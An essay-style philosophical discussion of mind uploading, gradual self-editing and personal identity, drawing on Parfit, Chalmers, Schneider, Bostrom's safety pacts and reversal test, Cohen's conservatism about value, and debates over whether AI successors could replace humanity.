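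Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains who behave normally and say they feel the same, the idea that gradual uploading kills them will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". He may well be right about public opinion. But Turner and Schneider (2020) observe in *Could You Merge With AI?* that a conscious copy would probably believe it was the original person whether or not it was, because it would have the same memories. The popularity of uploading would therefore not show that people survived it.

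### Fifty years of small changes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two ways a person now can be linked to a person in the past. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing from when she was five, but each year of her life is strongly connected to the next.

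*Future Minds* (Schneider, 2008) retells a puzzle, published by Thomas Reid in 1785, that shows why the chain is useful. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. He becomes an officer who captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. Later he becomes a general who remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If having someone's memories makes you that person, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the general is not the boy, which is a contradiction. The psychological theory can avoid it by requiring only a chain of memories, which links the general to the boy through the officer.

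But a chain can be unbroken even when very little is left of what it started with. If 95% of a person's psychological connections survive each year, the share that survives *t* years is:

C(t) = 0.95^t

This gives 95% after one year, 60% after ten and about 8% after fifty. Each yearly link is equally strong, so someone who cares about continuity would say the person has survived all fifty years, while someone who cares mainly about direct connections would say most of what mattered about the earlier person has gone. Parfit thought connectedness mattered more than continuity.

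The 8% figure assumes that every connection is equally likely to disappear. If 60% of the connections are permanent and the other 40% shrinks by an eighth each year, the person still loses 5% in the first year but keeps about 60% after fifty years. If adult personality is as stable as Replication Index claims, ordinary people may be closer to this second pattern. An upload that could edit any part of its mind would have no permanent connections unless it chose to leave some alone. It might also change much faster than a human, since at a thousand times human speed it would go through fifty years of experience in about 18 days.

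### When each stage approves of the next

Suppose Ana edits her mind once a year and accepts any edit that preserves at least 95% of her current values. She starts by making grief a little milder. The next year she tones down her irritation, and later she loosens her attachment to her family. If every edit removes the full 5%, after fifty edits she has about 8% of the values she started with. At the start, Ana would have refused to make that change all at once, but she never agreed to an edit that she considered large.

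Each version of her judges the next edit by her current values, which earlier edits have already changed. By the time she considers removing the last of her love for her brother, she may love him so little that the love hardly seems worth keeping.

The final Ana's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the changes were good for her. She might be glad because grief and family ties had made her life worse, or because the edits removed the parts of her mind that would have objected.

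The first Ana's objections aren't decisive either. A ten-year-old boy may be appalled to hear that he will one day enjoy long conversations about politics, yet he may grow up to be right about what he enjoys. In Bostrom's description of early enhancement, a person stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football. The person finds new friends to discuss more serious subjects with, and together they set up a group to help political prisoners. Bostrom presents this as an improvement, and the enhanced person would agree, though the old friends might not.

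Asking only someone who has experienced both lives doesn't solve the problem. The later Ana remembers loving her brother, but her edited emotions may make the memory seem flatter than the experience was.

Edits also differ in how deeply they affect identity. Schneider argues that the psychological theory gives clear answers only in extreme cases. By that theory, erasing someone's entire childhood would destroy much of the person, while using tiny robots to repair ageing cells would destroy nothing. She thinks the theory's answer is unclear for intermediate changes, such as erasing a bad relationship, and that the route to superintelligence may involve many of them.

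Some philosophers add that a person needs a story that makes sense of their life as a whole. On this *narrative view*, which Turner and Schneider discuss, Ana might remain the same person if she could explain why she had given up each trait and how those decisions fitted together. This gives her a more active part in preserving her identity than a chain of memories does. But people are good at finding reasons for what they have already done, so a coherent story would not show that the first Ana could have accepted the ending. If software composed the story for her, it might not preserve her identity at all, because she would not have worked it out herself.

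### Chalmers and Schneider on gradual replacement

Chalmers imagines that doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that work the same way. After 100 months, no biological brain is left. Chalmers thinks Dave survives the first month, because it is hard to see how changing 1% of a system could turn it into somebody else. The same applies to every later month. Since identity carries over from one step to the next, he concludes that the final system is Dave.

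A critic could reply that survival comes in degrees, so each replacement kills Dave a little. Chalmers answers that the matter in our brains is replaced over the years anyway, which by the same logic would be gradually killing all of us. He also considers a faster version, in which the replacement takes a few hours and Dave is awake throughout. If his consciousness continues from each moment to the next, it forms a single stream, which Chalmers regards as an extremely strong reason to say that the same person is still there.

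Chalmers is less sure about copying the whole brain at once. Suppose a scan leaves the original unharmed, so there is a biological Dave and a digital one. It seems natural to say that the biological man is Dave and the digital one is a copy. But then it is hard to see how killing the biological Dave could turn the copy into him. Chalmers is inclined to be optimistic about this kind of uploading, but would hesitate before trying it.

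Schneider uses the same 1% steps to reach a different conclusion. She starts with an astronaut whose brain is destroyed during a scan and then rebuilt from new matter on a distant planet. If the astronaut on Earth had survived the scan, the person on the distant planet would clearly have been somebody else. The astronaut's survival can't change who that person is, so the person is a replica even if the astronaut dies. Schneider argues that someone whose neurons have all been replaced is also made entirely of new matter, and is therefore a replica too. Yet replacing 1% would clearly not create a replica, and there seems to be no threshold at which replacing more would. She concludes that something is deeply wrong with the theory that a person is a pattern of information.

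The disagreement is over whether the fully replaced Dave is really like the astronaut's replica on the planet. An important difference is that Dave's brain kept working the whole time, with each new part working alongside the old ones, whereas the replica was assembled somewhere else from a recording. Schneider later discussed Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019). In the novel, Jake Sullivan pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the android, but climbs out of the scanner in his old body, as ill as before. Schneider suggests that a person may need an unbroken path through space and time as well as the right pattern, and only the man who leaves the scanner has such a path. This requirement could explain why the difference between Dave and the replica matters.

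Replacing Dave's neurons one by one inside his skull seems to meet that requirement. Turner and Schneider describe a less clear case, an imaginary product called "Merge" that moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. *Artificial You*, a review of Schneider's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, says that her modified theory draws no principled line between uploading and the minor, gradual enhancements that people would presumably survive.

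Chalmers has the better argument about slow replacement that leaves every function unchanged, because ordinary brains already replace their matter and nobody regards this as death. But Ana's edits change how her mind works. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of their mind if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. Ana's fifty edits could meet that standard. She might then still be Ana, still own her savings and still be responsible for her old promises, but have almost nothing left of the personality she had when she made them. Her survival might be good for her, but it would not preserve the human traits she had edited out.

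Turner and Schneider are more cautious. They warn that radical changes to memory or personality could break continuity, and recommend "metaphysical humility" because philosophers have argued about identity for centuries without settling it. They also separate identity from consciousness, since an upload might be fully conscious and still be a different person. They provisionally advise people to avoid enhancements that replace brain tissue and to prefer biological ones.

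*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* raises a problem for people who hope to become posthuman themselves. They usually defend uploading by saying that a person is just a pattern, which a computer could continue. But following Parfit, the paper argues that personal survival matters only if identity is more than a pattern. If it isn't, they need another reason to care whether they are the ones who become posthuman. Some might accept this and be content with having a successor. Schneider notes that even people who think the self is an illusion could value adding more superintelligence to the universe. They would not see a changed identity as a loss, because they don't believe there is a self to lose.

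### Safety pacts

A person could protect themselves against unwanted drift by giving someone else the power to undo it. Bostrom calls this a *safety pact*. Before modifying her mind, Ana would authorise people she trusts to reverse the change if they believed it had altered her in a way she would not have approved of beforehand. She could also give an unmodified copy of herself this power for a set period. The copy would share her original values and know her better than any friend could.

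The effect of such a pact depends on which version of Ana is the overseer. If she makes a new overseer before every edit, last year's copy will approve each 5% change, just as Ana does, and after fifty edits she will again be left with 8% of her original values. If the overseer is always the first Ana, and she requires that at least half of her original values remain, she will allow thirteen edits and veto the fourteenth. After that, no later version could move further from the first Ana's values, however much it had learned.

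The main objection to safety pacts is that they can stop growth as well as damage. If a twelve-year-old could veto every later change in her personality, she might never become an adult. Bostrom's objection to banning all enhancement applies here on a smaller scale. Learning can also change a person's character, so an overseer who wanted to prevent all drift would have to supervise what Ana read and whom she met.

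A more flexible overseer might ask whether the first Ana would approve of a change if she fully understood it. Bostrom suggests exploring how safety pacts relate to philosophical theories that similarly define value by what someone would want under ideal conditions. But to understand a superintelligence's mind, the overseer might need many of the same enhancements, which could change her values too. An unenhanced overseer would have to judge a mind far cleverer than her own, which might be able to talk her into anything.

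Reversal also becomes harder to justify as time passes. Undoing an edit after a day would erase a day of Ana's memories. Undoing thirty years of edits would replace someone who had her own friends and plans, and who might beg the overseer not to do it. A short deadline for reversals would avoid this, but it would give little protection against drift too slow to notice in time.

Ana could instead try to keep her connections to the past without blocking change. Turner and Schneider point out that diaries, phones and wearable cameras can help people recover lost memories, which strengthens identity on the psychological theory. If 5% of her surviving connections faded each year and her records restored 5% of those she had lost, the share remaining would settle at 50% instead of falling towards zero. But records restore facts more easily than feelings. Ana could watch a video of her brother's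 wedding and learn that she had cried with happiness, yet still feel nothing for him.

Turner and Schneider also want regulators to make companies tell customers about the dispute over personal identity, as drug companies disclose side effects. They compare this to genetic testing in the United States, where many medical centres require patients to meet a counsellor before the test and again to discuss the results. Customers would still make the decision. But to help Ana, a counsellor would need to discuss where all fifty edits might lead before she made the first one, while she still had the values that would make her hesitate.

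## Does a human trait need an advantage to be worth keeping?

Grief doesn't help Ana, the uploaded nurse, check accounts, and it makes some of her days worse. If the premises of the evolutionary-advantage argument hold, competition will probably remove a trait like this. Someone could accept that forecast and still think that losing grief, humour or a body would be a real loss.

### Fitness and worth

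Bostrom imagines someone who is content to let the eudaemonic agents disappear because, in that person's view, their rivals are fitter and therefore more worthy of the world's resources. He replies that if a disease killed every mammal on Earth, it would have proved fitter than the mammals, but the result would not be good.

Fitness depends partly on rules that people can change, such as the tax that would stop the eudaemonic agents' share of wealth from shrinking. If a trait's worth were the same as its fitness, a parliament could make Ana's love for her brother more valuable by changing a tax rate.

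A more careful defender of fitness might argue that evolution has produced consciousness, language and reason, so perhaps whatever it favours next will be valuable too. Bostrom replies that we would see a record of progress however unlikely that progress was. Suppose that life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent beings evolved. All intelligent beings would then live on the remaining planets and look back on a long history of progress. So the record is weak evidence that progress was likely, and even a reliable trend could end.

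### Where reasons run out

Ana works to pay for the hardware that keeps her alive, and she wants to stay alive partly so that she can talk to her brother and laugh at his jokes. If she valued everything only for some further use, nothing would make any of it worth doing. Likewise, an upload that works only to pay for hardware, and wants the hardware only so that it can work, has no reason to do either.

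The chain therefore has to end in something with final value. If humour has final value, as Bostrom suggests, it can be worth keeping even if it never helps anyone earn a living.

This argument shows that something must have final value, but not that humour does. A hedonist would say that the chain always ends in pleasure, so a joke is worth only the pleasure it gives, and an easier source of the same pleasure would be just as good. Other considerations can also outweigh final value. Grief may be a fitting response to a death and still hurt Ana too much to be worth keeping. Probably nobody would claim that every human trait has final value. It might be reasonable to remove the need to sleep, for example, once it has no use.

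A person who wants to keep a trait needs to give a reason, but the reason doesn't have to be that the trait helps anyone compete.

### Testing for attachment to the familiar

People may value whatever they happen to have for its own sake. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which students received either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar at random. When offered a swap, about 90% kept what they had, although roughly half should have preferred the other gift to begin with.

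Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may simply have become fond of their mugs, which isn't irrational. A survey of Californian electricity customers is harder to explain this way. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other, and both chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose the service they already had, and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose the service they already had, and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

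Status quo bias is an irrational preference for things as they are. Bostrom and Ord propose the *reversal test* to detect it. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity and also bad to reduce it, they have to explain why the present amount is better than a little more or a little less. Most quantities could take many values, and only a few of those can be better than the values around them. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those few.

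Suppose people stay healthy until 70 on average, and a critic opposes a drug that would extend this to 90 because she thinks a life with no end in sight would lose its urgency. Under the reversal test, she must also say whether 50 would be better still. If she says no, she needs a reason to think that 70 is about right. The US President's Council on Bioethics was in a similar position. It worried about much longer lives and raised the possibility of undoing some of the last century's gains in lifespan. It said it would not favour this, but also that the present lifespan was not ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council dropped the subject there.

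The critic might answer that 90 would be better in itself but that the change would be too disruptive. The *double reversal test* is meant for such replies. Suppose a pollutant is about to cut healthy life from 70 years to 50, and the drug would exactly offset the loss. Most people would surely take the drug. Decades later the pollutant is disappearing, and people who have taken the drug can expect to stay healthy until 90. If they would refuse to start smoking to get back to 70, they seem to think that 90 is better even after allowing for the disruption. It is then hard to see why taking the drug would have been a mistake if there had never been a pollutant.

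Some preferences for the status quo pass the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord imagine making everyone four inches taller. Clothes, vehicles and buildings are designed for people of the present height, and being taller would bring no obvious benefit, so it makes sense to leave height alone. The philosopher Michael Sandel's opposition to genetic enhancement may also pass. He thinks parents should be more open to the children they happen to get, and he seems to want parents to have less influence than they have now. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord missed another way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they thought.

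Bostrom and Ord say their test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to include the best one. This limit matters here because competition threatens to remove the human body or human affection completely. Someone can oppose that without believing today's amount of affection is perfect.

The reversal test gives very little support to removing traits. Someone who values humour for its own sake may welcome more of it, in which case her objection to losing it doesn't suggest status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or most of what we find funny. This is a good argument for gaining new capacities, since future minds may enjoy things we can't imagine, but a much weaker one for giving up what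 we already enjoy.

### When to trust evolution

A trait that looks useless may have a use that nobody has noticed. Bostrom and Sandberg take this possibility seriously in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008). They note that medicine may have done more harm than good until about 1900, and improving a healthy body should be harder than repairing a sick one. They therefore suggest asking of any proposed enhancement why, if it is such a good idea, we haven't already evolved to be that way.

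They see three kinds of satisfactory answer.

- **Changed trade-offs.** Evolution designed the body for a different environment. A newborn's brain accounts for about 60% of its metabolism, and its head has to fit through the birth canal. A bigger brain was therefore dangerous for our ancestors, but plentiful food and caesarean sections have reduced the danger.
- **Value discordance.** Evolution favoured whatever left the most descendants, which may not be what we want. A mediocre mechanic could never design a BMW but could turn one into a device for collecting rainwater.
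- **Evolutionary restrictions.** Engineers have tools and materials that evolution never had, so a modest engineer may manage something that evolution could not.

If there is no good answer, the trait may be doing something important. Stimulants can keep people awake longer, but Bostrom and Sandberg warn that sleep has poorly understood functions besides saving energy. An upload that deleted its need for sleep to save time could lose the benefits of those functions.

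Ana could apply the same heuristic to her grief. Perhaps grief persisted because people who dread losing someone take better care of them. If so, deleting it might weaken her love for her brother, and she should find out before making the edit. But if researchers established that grief did nothing else for her, the heuristic would give her no reason to keep it. She would still have to decide whether her life would be better without grief, because the heuristic is only a guide to how a mind works.

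Value discordance, the difference between what evolution selects for and what we value, is usually an argument for changing human nature. Cruelty and cheating may have helped some of our ancestors reproduce, but we would be better off without them. Value discordance can also be an argument for keeping a trait, because a trait that doesn't help us reproduce may still be good by our own standards.

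### Keeping what already exists

Bostrom and Ord compare outcomes by how good they are. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that people also have reason to keep particular things. His *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what exists, provided it has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. The bias is not absolute, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains the essay.

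Cohen gives three grounds for the bias. A person can value something as the particular thing it is, not merely for how much value it has. They can also value it because of its special relation to them. More briefly, he suggests that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything.

Suppose an engineer offers Ana a new brother who is kinder and funnier, on condition that the old one dies. The engineer will adjust her memories so that she loves the new one just as much. She would refuse, and most people would think her right, whether or not she believed her brother was the best one available.

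The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* grants that Cohen's principle is extremely intuitive but rejects it as status quo bias turned into a theory. One way to develop the objection is to imagine that superintelligent machines had come first and somebody proposed replacing them with humans. Cohen's principle would then favour the machines, so it can't show that humans are better than machines. Cohen could accept this, because he wasn't arguing that existing things are better than their replacements.

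Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that a preference for the status quo can be fully rational. His opening example is New Coke, which did much better than the old formula in blind taste tests. Customers were angry at losing the original when New Coke replaced it in 1985. Nebel thinks there can be a reason for keeping things that applies only to those that already exist, and that a preference based on such a reason would pass the reversal test. He doesn't think that being the status quo is itself a reason to keep something.

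Other philosophers explain Cohen's examples differently. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, observes that people who judge actions by their results can account for many of the examples by valuing historical significance for its own sake. A perfect replica of a medieval cathedral would lack the original's history. By the same reasoning, humanity's history might make it worth more than an equally happy species created last week. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) argues that certain features of a thing directly justify conserving it, so people can defend conserving it without defending status quo bias.

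These theories protect different things. Nebel distinguishes three versions in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*. One rests on respect for existing things that have value in themselves, and another on what it means to value something. He prefers a third, which rests on concern for beings whose lives can go well or badly. On this version, Ana's brother has a strong claim to protection because being replaced would be bad for him, but his sense of humour has no separate claim because nothing can be good or bad for it. The theory would forbid killing people to make room for happier machines, but it would offer much less guidance on whether people born in 500 years should have hands.

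Cohen's own version might protect more if humanity as a whole counts as one valuable thing, as a language or a city might. But a language can survive after all its present speakers have died and most of its words have gradually changed. Anyone using Cohen's argument to defend preserving human traits would have to say how much humanity could change before it stopped being the same thing.

Cohen's followers would also have to say how strong the bias toward existing things should be. If they counted existing things at double their ordinary value, they would still accept a replacement worth three times as much if they had to choose. On some theories of value, a future mind's life might be worth far more than that. But people and superintelligences could often coexist. An AI that owned the solar system would lose very little by leaving Earth alone, so it could create nearly all the valuable new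 lives it wanted without replacing anybody.

### By whose standards?

Bostrom argues that people already have reason to want posthuman lives, even ones they can't yet imagine. He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is among a person's values if they would value it once they were fully acquainted with it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar gives the example of someone who likes music but can't yet follow Bach's Mass in B minor. The Mass may already be among that person's musical values if they would enjoy it once they knew it well. Bostrom suggests that some posthuman values may likewise already be ours.

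Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* recounts Agar's objection to Bostrom's theory. Posthumans with a much better sense of smell might find the scent of dog excrement delightful. On Bostrom's theory, the scent could then be among our values now, and parents would have some reason to alter their children to enjoy it. Agar thinks this is absurd, and compares Bostrom to a home buyer willing to buy a house "sight unseen".

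Agar prefers to judge by human standards. In his books he argues that an experience can be valuable for members of one species without being valuable for members of another. On this view, it is enough that Ana's love for her brother is valuable in a human life, whether or not it would still seem worthwhile to a superintelligence.

But standards of this kind can be too protective. By its own standards, an *Australopithecus* tribe might have had no reason to want music or mathematics. Humans also disagree with one another. A woman who longs to understand things no human brain could grasp has a human wish, and Agar has to explain why her standards count for less than her neighbour's.

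Vaccari goes further, arguing that nobody can establish that posthuman life would be better. A posthuman world would result from countless separate choices by people with different values, so nobody who agreed to it would know what they were agreeing to. Greater abilities also don't guarantee better lives. Somebody whose parents had engineered her to be a mathematical genius might prefer to drink beer and watch soap operas. In another example, which Vaccari borrows from a book by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and colleagues, Cynthia has unusual empathy and could have been an excellent social worker, but uses her gift to sell nonexistent properties to vulnerable pensioners.

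Vaccari also doubts that the values behind the project are as widely shared as its supporters assume. Bostrom once described "us" as people who live in cities, file taxes and know that the universe is about 13.7 billion years old. Vaccari cites a poll in which four out of five Americans did not accept that age.

This is a strong reply to anyone who promises that the distant future will be better if we redesign ourselves. It is less effective against individual changes, because a person can judge that ten more healthy years would be good for her without knowing what her descendants will be like in the year 3000. Bostrom's main claim is also the fairly modest one that, for most people alive now, some possible posthuman life could be good. Vaccari says his argument applies equally to people who reject enhancement because they expect posthumanity to be dreadful. If we can't know what posthuman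 lives would be like, we can't be sure that human ones are better.

### Accepting AI in our place

Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, provided that it is conscious and its welfare matters. He points out that we usually value companies and states, however complex, only for what they do for conscious beings, and that we close them down without guilt when they stop being useful. A civilisation of brilliant but unconscious machines would be like a company with no owners, staff or customers, and Bostrom calls it, in a sense, an uninhabited society. Consciousness alone would not satisfy him either, because he also objects to his "all work and no fun" scenario, whose joyless workers may be conscious.

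It is hard to know which machines are conscious. If Searle or Seth is right, what a machine is made of matters because it determines whether the machine is conscious.

Yudkowsky demands a much closer match to human values. He has argued that these values have many parts, and that a future shaped by a powerful mind lacking just one of them could be almost worthless. In one of his examples, a mind that has every other human value but never gets bored might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Ana might well have deleted her boredom in an early edit, since it is unpleasant and has no obvious value of its own.

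How bad it is to lose one part depends on how the parts combine. Suppose there are ten, each scoring 1 when fully present and 0 when absent. Losing one leaves nine-tenths of a future's worth if that worth is the sum of the scores, but nothing if it is their product. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the parts combine in a way closer to the product. It is believable that losing boredom or consciousness would destroy most of a future's worth, but not that losing a taste for spicy food would. Some people already care nothing for music, or never feel envy, and their lives can still be very good. The danger seems greatest if a single mind with a gap in its values controls everything, because nobody else could then supply what it lacked.

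Hanson is more willing to accept unfamiliar values. He has urged people to see AIs as descendants, because they will grow out of human culture and economies. Our biological descendants will also differ from us, and most people don't think that justifies preventing them from existing. Hanson has a point that strangeness alone is a poor reason to condemn a future. But descent is no better than fitness as a guide to worth. A paperclip maximiser built by a human company would be a descendant in his sense, and it might have no experiences at all. Human children, by contrast, usually inherit consciousness and the capacity for love without their parents having to design either.

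Others welcome successors outright. Moravec called future robots our "mind children". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable, and that people could take pride in bringing it about. Vaccari quotes the ethicist Brent Waters, who replied to a similar argument about biotechnology that nobody can assume "that because something is necessary it is therefore good". For example, a plague that kills all mammals might be unstoppable without being good.

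A better case for successors would rest on how good their lives could be. They might be happier than any human, live for millions of years and understand far more of the universe. If so, there is a strong reason to create them, but it would be a reason to replace people only if humans and successors could not coexist. Even then, Cohen would deny that the better lives automatically take priority. Supporters would also need good evidence that the successors were conscious before anyone gave up a human life for them.
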